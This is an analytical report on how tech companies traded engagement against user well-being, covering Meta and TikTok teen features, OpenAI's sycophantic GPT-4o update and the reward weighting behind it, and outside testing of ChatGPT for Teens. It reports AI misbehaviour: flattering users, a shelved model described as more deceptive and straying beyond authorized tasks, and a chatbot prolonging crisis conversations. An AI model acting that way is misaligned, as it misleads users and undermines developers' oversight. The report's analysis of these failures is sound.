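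No court had settled that dispute by June 2026. That month, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found "numerous disputes of fact" in a related case brought by 29 states (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The figures, dates and final decisions in these documents are fairly reliable, but the motives that plaintiffs infer from an employee's chat message are much less so.

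### Changes to the feed

In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. His colleagues later focused on the points that MSI ranking gave a post for the comments and shares it was predicted to get further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, cutting these points for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, so Facebook made this cut in spring 2020.

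Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the cut to everything else. Hagey and Horwitz quote the memo she wrote after meeting with him that April. She reported that he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The memo gives no figure for what would have counted as material.

This condition made an effective fix very hard to approve, because Zuckerberg was judging the fix by the metric that his staff wanted to correct. The proposal was meant to stop the feed from optimizing for some of the comments and reshares that MSI counted, so if it worked, MSI would probably fall.

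Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any ranking system and that the company has a team to find and limit the damage. In August 2021, about 16 months after Stepanov's memo, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political content. Backstrom said that on sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits. Limiting the fix to such subjects is defensible, since resharing a cake recipe does little harm. But the condition Stepanov recorded was about MSI and would have ruled out a broad fix no matter how much harm the fix prevented.

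### Hiding like counts

In 2019 Mosseri, by then head of Instagram, announced that Instagram would test hiding like counts on posts. Meta's researchers were confident that seeing the counts made people compare themselves with others, and they linked such comparison to loneliness and poor body image. The experiment, Project Daisy, had two versions. "Pure Daisy" hid the counts on everyone's posts except the user's own, and "Popular Daisy" left them visible for certain accounts with large followings. Both reduced negative comparison, and Pure Daisy reduced it more.

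Daisy also lowered advertising revenue by 1% and time spent by 0.29%, according to an internal document quoted in the school districts' brief. Zuckerberg wrote that there was "something nice about not quantifying" likes, but was unconvinced that a full launch would be positive. After he reviewed the project in February 2020, staff noted that Instagram would need stronger evidence. That October, researchers recommended launching Daisy. Meta instead stopped funding the team late that year, then released Daisy as an optional setting in May 2021.

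The researchers had predicted that an optional version would achieve very little. An internal document from August 2021, which the Commonwealth of Massachusetts quotes, supports that prediction. It reports that 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default, almost fifty times the share. About two-thirds of people who started with hidden counts brought them back, which suggests that many users did want to see them.

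According to Massachusetts's paraphrase, Meta publicly said that Daisy was less effective than it had hoped. The state calls this false. Meta's explanation is hard to judge because the plaintiffs give the exact cost of Daisy but describe its benefit only as "statistically significant", and even a tiny effect can be statistically significant in a very large test. But employees called Daisy a rare change that could improve well-being for almost everyone on the platform, and one wrote that if Meta couldn't launch it, she doubted the company would launch any broad change for the sake of well-being.

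### Cosmetic-surgery filters

In October 2019, Meta temporarily banned camera filters that imitate plastic surgery, for example by reshaping a user's nose or jaw. It then consulted about 20 outside experts, most of whom thought the filters could harm users, especially girls and people with a history of mental illness. In November, Margaret Gould Stewart, a vice president of product design, asked colleagues to write the ban into company policy. Everyone in the email discussion agreed until another executive, Andrew Bosworth, said Zuckerberg questioned whether the filters did "real harm".

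Staff prepared a briefing for a meeting with Zuckerberg on April 2, 2020, but he made the decision by email the day before, and the meeting never took place. He decided to let users create and share the filters, though Instagram would not promote them in its gallery of effects. He wrote that people clearly wanted the filters and that he had seen no data suggesting they were harmful. Stewart replied that she would support the decision but didn't think it was right given the risks, and mentioned that one of her daughters had been in hospital twice, partly because of body dysmorphia. Meta lifted the ban in May.

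Reuters' *Instagram chief defends youth mental health decisions at trial* (2026) describes emails shown at a trial in Los Angeles. The policy, communications and well-being teams wanted to keep the ban while they collected more data on harm to teenage girls. Zuckerberg and Mosseri preferred an option that the emails described as "a notable well-being risk" with less impact on growth. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs, warned that critics would rightly accuse Meta of putting growth over responsibility.

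Meta's executives defended the decision in court on several grounds:

- Zuckerberg said Meta had allowed the filters in support of free expression, CBS News reported, but that it shouldn't create or recommend them itself.
- He called removing them "paternalistic", according to WYSU (2026).
- He also said there was too little evidence of harm and that he had a "high bar" for blocking such tools, Sentinel Colorado reported.
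- Mosseri said he had been balancing several considerations, and that Instagram still prohibited filters that overtly promoted plastic surgery.

The free-expression argument is serious for adults, and expert opinion is not a measured effect. But Zuckerberg demanded data only on harm, although the growth concern was also unmeasured. A document in the school districts' brief predicts a loss "simply because any restriction is likely to reduce engagement if people go elsewhere". Meta lifted the ban based on that prediction and turned down the option that would have produced the missing data on harm.

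### Private accounts for teenagers

A private Instagram account limits who can see and contact its owner. After a researcher recommended making all teenagers' accounts private by default, Instagram took about five years to fully launch the change.

| Date | Recommendation or estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2019 | After interviews with users, a researcher recommends private accounts for all teenagers. The growth team expects this to "smash engagement" | Meta asks for further study |
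| April 2020 | The growth team estimates a loss of 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year | Leadership rejects new defaults |
| August 2020 | The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams recommend launching. The growth team objects that Meta would have 2.2% fewer teenage daily users in five years | Meta doesn't launch |
| 2021 | | New US users under 16 see a sign-up screen with "private" already selected |
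| Late 2024 | | Meta makes existing teenagers' accounts private too, as part of Teen Accounts |

Meta also expected private accounts to prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. In their brief, the school districts multiply this by 365 and accuse Meta of facilitating 1.9 billion unwanted interactions "between adults and minors" in a year. But Meta's estimate covers all unwanted interactions, not only those between adults and minors.

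The benefit of the 2021 version is also uncertain. One employee complained that it had a terrible effect on teenagers' engagement and "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics", Meta's measures of harmful behavior. He thought its purpose was to please regulators so they wouldn't block a planned Instagram for children under 13. If he was right, Meta lost some usage for a version too weak to do much good.

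Meta presents the episode as evidence in its favor. Its spokesman said that eight in ten young people had accepted the private setting at sign-up in internal tests (Anchorage Daily News, 2023). In *Beyond the Headlines*, Meta lists private accounts among the "countless decisions" it made for teenagers' safety that could hurt engagement and growth. This is true of the final decision but much harder to reconcile with August 2020, when Meta sided with the one team that objected to launching over the five that recommended it.

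In April 2020, two well-being researchers gave an argument for public accounts besides growth, writing that tighter settings would keep new users from forming good connections with strangers. But according to the plaintiffs, leadership had already made its decision and asked the researchers for a story to justify it.

Fortune (2026) reported that Mosseri told the Los Angeles jury it was "really hard to imagine any instance where prioritizing safety isn't good for revenue". Daisy appears to be a counterexample, with its 1% loss of advertising revenue. He may have meant that safety helps revenue in the long run because a safer product keeps its users and its reputation, but the growth team's five-year forecast for private accounts still showed a loss.

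### Rules that decide before the test

Some of Meta's launch rules limited what a team could try. When staff developed Take a Break in 2021, they wanted to test it as a default for new teenage users. According to the school districts' brief, they couldn't, because leadership considered it a "one-way door", meaning that it would look terrible to switch off such a protection once everyone had it. Under the team's plan, they would also disregard any version that caused a material loss in usage or revenue. As a result, Meta never learned how much good the strongest version would have done.

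Meta also had limits that worked in users' favor. Its technical documents capped how much a change to the ranking software could worsen safety measures. With such a cap, a team can't use a large gain in usage to justify unlimited harm. But the cap was 0.24% for teenagers and 0.1% for the general population, so teenagers, who most needed protection, had less of it. Meta's own expert conceded under questioning that this reading was "intuitively plausible".

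### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the Meta cases, staff proposed a safer design and executives worried that it would lower usage. In April 2025, OpenAI instead had to choose between releasing a more engaging version of ChatGPT and the more cautious option of keeping the existing one.

To update GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI engineers made many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes. They chose the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, then A/B tested them with samples of users. Users preferred the answers from the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

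Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what the company calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge whether it behaves as it should. A member of the team said HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

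OpenAI gave a milder account of this warning in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), writing that some expert testers had found the model "slightly off" but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. The two accounts could describe the same conversations, since excessive praise is partly a matter of tone. The difference still matters because a vague unease is easier to overrule than a named fault that the company's own model specification forbids.

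OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. The people making the decision therefore weighed good test scores and positive user reactions against the impressions of a few colleagues. They chose to launch, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

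OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

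The cause lay in the reward signals. OpenAI had added a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In simplified form, an answer's total reward is

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$$

where $r_1$ is its score on the main signal, $r_2$ is its score from user ratings, and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ add up to 1. Suppose an honest answer about the cereal cafe scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of 0.3, the honest answer wins by 0.68 to 0.62. If their weight rises to 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64, and training will make flattery more likely. This is how several small changes, each of which looked good when OpenAI tested it alone, could together make the model much worse.

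The A/B test was a poor check on this problem because it measured whether users liked the model, and OpenAI had already used the new reward signal to train the model partly on what users liked. A short test can also favor praise, because users may enjoy it in one answer but tire of it after three days.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to treat behavior problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release. It also promised to let some volunteers try certain models earlier and to explain even small updates to the public. Finally, it said it would block a release on the basis of human judgment if necessary, even when A/B tests looked good. This last commitment is the most important because it directly reverses the April decision.

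Outsiders had little way to check whether OpenAI kept these promises. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted in July 2025 that the company had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The public also didn't know who had approved the release. Georgetown Law connected the episode with earlier departures of safety staff and reports of shorter safety testing. These factors may have contributed, but the missing sycophancy test is a more direct explanation.

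The rollback was also less complete than it looked. OpenAI withdrew the version that had embarrassed it in public and went back to GG, a version from late March, as the default. GG was less obviously sycophantic, but it was among the last couple of updates, which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said had been too sycophantic. The company kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

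Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and some of the crises happened that spring and summer. Individual cases can't show how many of the crises a less flattering model would have prevented.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the default model with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could still miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

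Many users disliked the safer version. Some said it was colder and that they had lost a friend. *Friend or Tool?* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the version's tone as "muted" and reports that the backlash led OpenAI to partially restore the older model within 24 hours. In mid-October, Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues, so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users could now pick a personality for it. That month, Turley told staff in his "Code Orange" message that the safer version wasn't connecting with users.

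This reversal was milder than Meta's decision on like counts. With Daisy, Meta kept the riskier design as the default and let users look for the safer one. OpenAI kept the safer model as the default, which protected people who never changed it, and let others choose the riskier one. The people who seek out a flattering companion may be those most attached to it. But there is also a good argument for letting them have it, since most adults who like a warmer tone are in no danger, and losing a familiar chatbot overnight can itself cause distress.

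OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. ChatGPT is so large that this was still hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them objected strongly, but the removal put much less usage at risk than it would have the previous August.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether an AI system does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

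The decision suggests that bad results for a model's behavior can now block a release at OpenAI, as the company promised in May 2025. The delay was short, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

OpenAI's refusal to sell a model that lies about what it did or gets into other systems is much weaker evidence of how it will act on well-being. A company that pays for an AI agent to handle its accounts doesn't want such a model, so refusing to sell it protects both the public and OpenAI's business. But users affected by sycophancy often like it and come back for more, so vetoing a flattering model could mean giving up usage that an A/B test had already measured.

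### When well-being evidence wins

The size of the usage loss predicts these outcomes better than the strength of the evidence. Facebook accepted the reshare fix for politics and health but not for the whole feed. It cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, and activity didn't change. OpenAI retired GPT-4o when few people still used it. The main exception is private accounts for teenagers, where the full change came only after years of pressure from regulators, parents and courts.

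A company can rely less on usage in its launch decisions by setting a limit on harm before anyone sees the usage results. If OpenAI had agreed in March 2025 not to release any model above a certain sycophancy score, HH's popularity wouldn't have been a reason to launch it. The limit also has to be at least as strict for vulnerable users as for everyone else. Meta's ranking rule was less strict for vulnerable users.

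Companies should require the same standard of proof for harm as for growth. Zuckerberg wanted data on the harm from filters but accepted a plausible guess about growth. A fairer process would either accept well-founded predictions of both or measure both, keeping a temporary protection in place during measurement. It would also test the strongest version of a safety feature, because testing only the optional version will show very little effect.

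Finally, it matters who can refuse a launch. Meta's well-being staff could recommend a launch, and the Model Behavior team could say that HH felt wrong, but other people made the decision, and they were partly responsible for usage. If a safety team had a veto, those people would have to overrule it openly and give their reasons. Among chatbot makers' promises, OpenAI's from 2025 comes closest to this. The hardest test of that promise will be a model that brings more people back each day but that a few experienced testers say shouldn't be released. No company is publicly known to have refused a launch under those conditions.

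## Teen safety features: defaults, uptake and outside tests

Companies that hesitate to launch a safer design will often still add safety features such as break reminders, time limits and parental controls. These features leave the feed or the chatbot unchanged and give the company something to announce. Whether they help anyone depends on what happens after launch, including whether teens and parents use them.

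A feature does a teenager good only if she gets through five steps. It has to exist in the version of the app she uses, and it has to be on. It has to reach her when she needs it, which it may not do if the app takes her for an adult. It has to be hard to dismiss. Finally, it has to change what she does. If $p_1$ is the share of teenagers who get through the first step, $p_2$ the share of those who also get through the second, and so on, the share who benefit is

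$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5$$

Suppose 100,000 teenagers regularly scroll late into the night, and the company offers them a reminder to stop. The shares below are invented.

| Step | Default reminder | Optional reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Their version of the app has the reminder | 90% | 90% |
| The reminder is on | 95% | 2% |
| It appears during a late session | 70% | 70% |
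| They don't swipe it away | 20% | 60% |
| They stay off the app for the rest of the night | 50% | 80% |
| Teenagers who benefit | 5,985 | 605 |

The example assumes that people who choose a reminder take it more seriously than people who get one automatically. Even so, the default reminder helps about ten times as many teenagers as the optional one. But it doesn't help 94 out of every 100 teenagers, about half of them because they swipe it away. If the company made the reminder harder to dismiss, so that 60% heeded it, it would help 17,955. Extending the current reminder to the last 10% of app versions would help only 665 more.

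### Optional tools and defaults

Platforms rarely publish the real shares, but lawsuits have revealed many of them. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) collects figures for Meta and TikTok, and *Measuring Risk II* (2026) covers Snap and YouTube. Both authors write for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy center at Georgetown University. Most of the figures come from the companies' own statistics, which the plaintiffs' filings and expert witnesses made public.

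| Feature | On by default? | Share using it |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram, Take a Break (original version) | No | 0.4% of teenagers |
| Instagram, parental supervision | No | 0.38% of US youth users, March 2025 |
| Facebook, parental supervision | No | 0.15% of minors |
| Snapchat, Family Center | No | Under 0.33% of teenagers |
| TikTok, screen time breaks | No | About 1.5% of users, 2024–25 |
| TikTok, sleep reminders | No | 0.7–1.8% of users, 2024–25 |
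| TikTok, daily screen time limit | Yes | 77–91% of users, 2024–25 |

Chapman and Steinberg also cite a document that puts the share of Instagram users who had adopted parental controls in March 2025 at 0.0038%. That figure is probably a mistake. The decimal form of 0.38% is 0.0038, so someone may have added a percent sign to the decimal.

Before launching Take a Break as an optional reminder, Meta predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't use it. The decision to launch was easy because Meta expected no effect on time spent or revenue.

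Uptake was low even though many users were unhappy with how long they spent. In a survey of Instagram users in nine countries, 38% felt they had spent more time there than they liked, and nearly 20% said they had a problem controlling it. TikTok's research found that between 20% and 59% of users, depending on the expert report, wanted more tools for managing their time, but only 37% knew the existing ones existed. One of the plaintiffs' experts counted seven steps to change TikTok's settings. But people also say they want to cut down and then don't, so better-placed settings wouldn't have brought uptake anywhere near 38%.

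Parental supervision is harder to get families to use because both a parent and a teenager have to act. Some families may not bother because the standard settings suit them. But according to an internal discussion that Chapman and Steinberg quote, Snap at first wanted Family Center mainly as something to show regulators, journalists and concerned parents, a purpose it could serve with hardly any users.

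TikTok's figures show the same effect of defaults as Instagram's test of hidden like counts. The limit that was on by default had at least fifty times the uptake of the breaks that users had to find for themselves. Instagram made Take a Break the default for teenagers when it introduced Teen Accounts in 2024, almost three years after launching it as an option. Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*, that teenagers who don't want a break can swipe the notification away, so Meta's change addressed the second step but not the fourth.

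### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

TikTok's daily limit shows how little a default can achieve, because teenagers have the passcode needed to get past it. The prompt appears after 60 minutes, and entering the passcode takes what KEYT calls an active decision, so the limit is harder to dismiss than a notification.

TikTok tested the prompt, and the State of Kentucky described the result in a complaint against the company. According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, teenagers' average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a drop of 1.4% that left it 47 minutes over the limit.

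Even when the average reduction is small, a few people may benefit. If one teenager in twenty had cut back by half an hour and the rest had ignored the prompt, the average would also have fallen by a minute and a half. But Kentucky alleges that TikTok didn't try to make the prompt more effective after seeing the result.

According to the complaint, TikTok also planned to judge the feature by three measures of success, none of which was a reduction in screen time. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) quotes a project manager as saying, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." A plaintiff selected this evidence, and one manager's remark may not reflect the whole company's motive. The list of measures is stronger evidence, because a team works toward the measures it is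 judged by.

TikTok also limited how much its tools could reduce use. Chapman and Steinberg cite an internal message in which its research and development chief accepted a 5% drop in time spent among minors and excessive users. Staff then tracked the tools to make sure they stayed within such "guardrails". One in ten users aged 13 to 17 spent more than about 242 minutes a day on TikTok. For a user at that level, a 5% cut is about 12 minutes, which leaves almost four hours. ABC News, citing the complaint, reports that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the 60-minute prompt cut teenagers' use by more than 10%. The two thresholds may come from different stages of the work.

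One of the plaintiffs' experts reports that in TikTok's tests, its screen time tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 on weekends. That is far more than the 1.5-minute reduction in the Kentucky complaint. Ten minutes is also about 9% of 108.5 minutes, which is more than the 5% guardrail allowed. The larger figure may cover several tools together or a stricter version of one. If it's right, TikTok had a design that made a noticeable difference to an average teenager's day, which makes the guardrail more important.

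The optional break videos did worse at the fourth step. They appear in the feed and suggest stopping, but viewers can scroll past them like any other video. In an undated internal study, 91% of users watched less than five seconds. Only 0.62% of minors had turned the videos on, according to another document.

### YouTube's reminders and autoplay

YouTube completed the second step earlier than Instagram, but in a discussion of its 2025 goals for teenagers' well-being, staff wrote that they didn't know if its default break and bedtime reminders "work" and "haven't looked too deeply". YouTube knew in 2019 that about 7% of its teenage viewers were watching after midnight on school nights. It could compare that share between teenagers with and without the bedtime reminder, using the kind of A/B test that platforms routinely run on other features.

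YouTube measured autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, much more carefully. The 2015 launch raised watch time by 8% on desktop computers and 4% overall, and executives called it the most impactful launch in the company's history. The plaintiffs say YouTube's research later found that autoplay's share of watch time roughly doubled at night.

In 2021 YouTube turned autoplay off by default for 13- to 17-year-olds. This goes further than a reminder because the next video doesn't play unless the viewer starts it. It was also a real concession, since autoplay had added a lot of watch time. However, internal documents described the switch for turning it back on as "very prominent" and easy to understand, while the plaintiffs say YouTube buried its screen time tools in the settings. A teenager could therefore undo this protection more easily than add another. Making autoplay easy to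 turn back on is defensible if YouTube wanted to respect teenagers' choices, but then the screen time tools should have been as easy to find.

### An outside audit of Instagram

Court documents mostly cover uptake and usage. Someone has to open an account and try a tool to find out whether it works. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, published in September 2025, tested Instagram's tools this way. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, produced it with the academic research group Cybersecurity for Democracy and child-safety organizations including Fairplay and the Molly Rose Foundation.

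The testers tried 47 of the safety tools that Instagram had announced. They set up accounts as teenagers and adults and acted out situations that each tool should handle, including attempts to get around it. They judged that 8 tools (17%) worked fully, 9 (19%) reduced harm but had limitations, and 30 (64%) were ineffective or no longer available. Some of the 30 failed at the first step. Night-time muting of notifications worked, but blocks on searches for self-harm content were easy to get around.

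Meta replied that the report misrepresented its efforts and misstated how its tools work. It also said that teenagers in its protected accounts saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Meta and the testers could both be right, because Meta described outcomes while the testers mostly checked whether each tool worked. The 17% figure also gives every tool equal weight, although private accounts probably matter more than a minor comment filter. Béjar is a long-standing critic of Meta who later testified for the states suing it. But anyone with two phones could repeat most of these tests and check whether a tool still exists.

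Ortutay reported that the Cybersafety Research Center also recently examined dozens of safety tools from Meta and other companies and said that most fell short. Béjar told her that Meta should be judged "on effectiveness, not effort". The two-hour daily limit that Meta accepted in an August 2026 settlement does more at the fourth step than any of these reminders, because only a parent can lift it.

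### ChatGPT's parental controls and age prediction

OpenAI began with optional tools, as social media platforms had. Its parental controls, introduced in September 2025, let parents turn off memory or image generation, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if OpenAI's systems detect signs of possible self-harm. But parents must first link their account to their teenager's. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) explains that linking requires the teenager's permission, and eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* notes that teenagers can later unlink the accounts, which sends their parents a notification.

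OpenAI hasn't said how many families link their accounts. At a session in April 2026 it spoke of "good engagement from families", according to Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union program. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, asked for the figure that August on behalf of the Youth AI Safety Institute. They pointed out that parental controls on social media don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. If families linked accounts on ChatGPT as rarely as on Instagram, alerts would cover fewer than four teenagers in a thousand. Parents may be more worried about chatbots, so the true share could be much higher.

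Protections for teenagers also fail when a teenager poses as an adult, and many teenagers give a false birth date. To address this, OpenAI announced age prediction in January 2026. Its model estimates a user's age from signals such as the topics they discuss, the times of day they're active and the age they stated. An adult whom the model mistakes for a teenager can leave the teenage settings by verifying their age with an outside service.

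ChatGPT for Teens, announced on August 18, 2026, combined these pieces. It is a set of instructions, filters and interface features rather than a separate app or model. It includes a Study mode, which gives hints instead of answers, and Study Hours, during which new chats start in that mode. OpenAI also promised to alert parents about eating disorders.

In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, child-safety experts wanted extensive independent testing of the product before anyone recommended it to families. The Youth AI Safety Institute was already well placed to do this, because it had spent weeks testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts before the launch.

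### The before-and-after test

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes two rounds of testing, from July 13 to August 17 and from August 25 to September 28. The testers used accounts registered to 13- to 17-year-olds, some of them linked to a parent, and sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each round. For the main comparison, they repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts.

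Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. This meant nobody could later adjust the standard to fit the answers.

| Answers to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Name a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Refer to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
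| Point to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Give at least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encourage talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Use urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The institute's headline that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals comes from the 74% figure, which is only three points lower than in the earlier round. If the rounds are treated as separate samples of 201 answers, a difference of less than about eight points in that row could easily be chance. Both rounds used the same prompts, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but three points is still too little to call a decline. The ten-point fall in hotline referrals is more likely to be real, and so is the rise in answers that suggest talking to an adult. Overall, the new version directed teenagers more often to people they know and less often to emergency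 services.

Results also varied widely by topic, which the averages don't show. On depression, the share of answers naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, and on psychosis from 64% to 32%. On substance use, it rose from 4% to 58%. On suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%, though 88% of answers gave some resource in each round. The institute requires 95% for what it calls Red Lines, harms that can be extreme or irreversible. ChatGPT fell short on three of the five Red Lines: suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and beliefs that reflect impaired reality.

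Some other behavior is less visible in the scores. Before the launch, nearly every answer to a crisis prompt contained a question, often a safety check about whether the teenager felt faint or had taken something. Afterwards, only 13% did. ChatGPT still invited people to stay, telling a tester with symptoms of psychosis, "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing." An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it asked the teenager to rate the app in the App Store. No training aim in the model specification would have prevented that request, because it came from the product around the model, and OpenAI had not made sure that it wouldn't appear during a crisis.

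### Parental alerts

The institute's most alarming finding is that no parent received an alert when testers posed as girls in crisis. The testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's, and played four girls: one with suicidal thoughts, one who was hurting herself and two with eating disorders. They spoke explicitly about these problems from the first few exchanges, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour.

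OpenAI says the test was faulty. It told the institute that alerts only work once accounts have been linked for about three hours, and later added this to its help page. It told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have been over before the parental controls became active (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). The institute checked and found that it had linked some accounts for less than three hours and others for longer, but it didn't say how many of each. Fowler, writing for the institute, adds that alerts also failed well after three hours (*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, 2026).

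OpenAI's objection weakens this experiment considerably, but it can't explain the results on accounts that testers used for weeks. Before the launch, one such account produced two alerts across 541 prompts that called for a crisis resource, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, another account produced two alerts across 251 such prompts, both within an hour of testing on the topic. That is a clear improvement in speed. The small number of alerts is also less damning than it sounds, because a parent doesn't need one for every prompt. But the alerts didn't show when the conversation had taken place, and OpenAI sent no more of them as the crisis conversations continued.

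The institute infers that alerts depend on a long history of sensitive conversations, not on how serious a disclosure is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework all year and mentions suicide one night would be poorly protected. The evidence doesn't establish the institute's inference, because the accounts with a long history had also been linked for a long time. Testers could separate the two explanations by linking a new account and waiting a day or two before disclosing a crisis. OpenAI could settle the question sooner by publishing what triggers an alert.

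For parents, the three-hour delay is a problem even if it fully explains the result. A frightened parent may link the accounts on the evening they most need an alert, and OpenAI's help page didn't mention the delay until after the test. OpenAI also announced alerts for eating disorders on August 18 but didn't launch them until September 10, and some other features arrived more than four weeks after the announcement.

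### Exits from Study mode, Quiet Hours and break reminders

Most of the remaining failures were at the fourth step. Study Hours puts "@study" in front of each message, and a teenager who deletes it returns to ordinary ChatGPT, which completed every assignment in the test. Even in Study mode, 43% of responses on a 13-year-old's account and 90% on a 17-year-old's included a button labelled "Show me the answer".

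OpenAI told Fried (2026, *Not safe for kids*) that the exit from Study Hours is intentional. The company said it had consulted education experts and teenagers and chosen a flexible tool over a strict parental lock. This design is reasonable for a 17-year-old, and the help page accurately describes Study Hours as a choice of where new chats start. But parents control the setting, and many of them would expect that their teenager can't bypass it.

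The test also doesn't show how many students would bypass Study mode. It measures how easily testers can do so, and a student who wants to pass an exam might choose the hints. The results with Study mode off are harder to excuse. ChatGPT showed a reminder about the mode in 91% of runs but did the homework in all 80 runs, compared with about 80% of the time before the launch. The reminder may have replaced some of ChatGPT's earlier refusals with a question that students could click past.

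Quiet Hours were stronger because they shut the app down completely, and a teenager could get back in only by changing the device's time zone. Break reminders rarely appeared. In nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, testers saw two, both in single chats of more than 150 messages, and none in three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. ChatGPT apparently bases reminders on the length of one chat rather than the total time a person has been using it, so a teenager who starts a new chat for each subject may never see one. OpenAI could fix this fairly easily, since it already tracks how often and when people use the product.

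### Teenagers on adult accounts

To test age prediction, the institute used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. The testers eventually said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT replied as if to a 13-year-old but never moved the accounts to the teenage version.

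OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately relies on several signals, not only on what a user says, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. Users get some extra protection in the meantime, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens. The institute saw no change in safeguards during its test, but it stopped after one week, so it showed that the switch is slow and could not rule out a later one.

OpenAI has good reason to be cautious, because a false prediction puts an adult under restrictions meant for children. But that adult only loses some features until they verify their age, while a 13-year-old can spend two weeks in a version that OpenAI itself considers unsuitable for her. OpenAI could apply the teenage settings as soon as a user says they are 13 and lift them if other signals point to an adult.

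### What worked, and how far to trust the test

Several protections worked in testing. ChatGPT refused every request that openly asked for romantic or sexual roleplay, both before and after the launch. It generally gave no methods of self-harm or plans for restrictive eating, and the clinicians judged many of its answers sound. It told a tester posing as a 13-year-old with an eating disorder that it wouldn't name a minimum number of calories or help her hide her behavior from her mother. These protections have an advantage over alerts and Study Hours because they are part of every answer, so a teenager doesn't have to switch them on and has no button to dismiss them.

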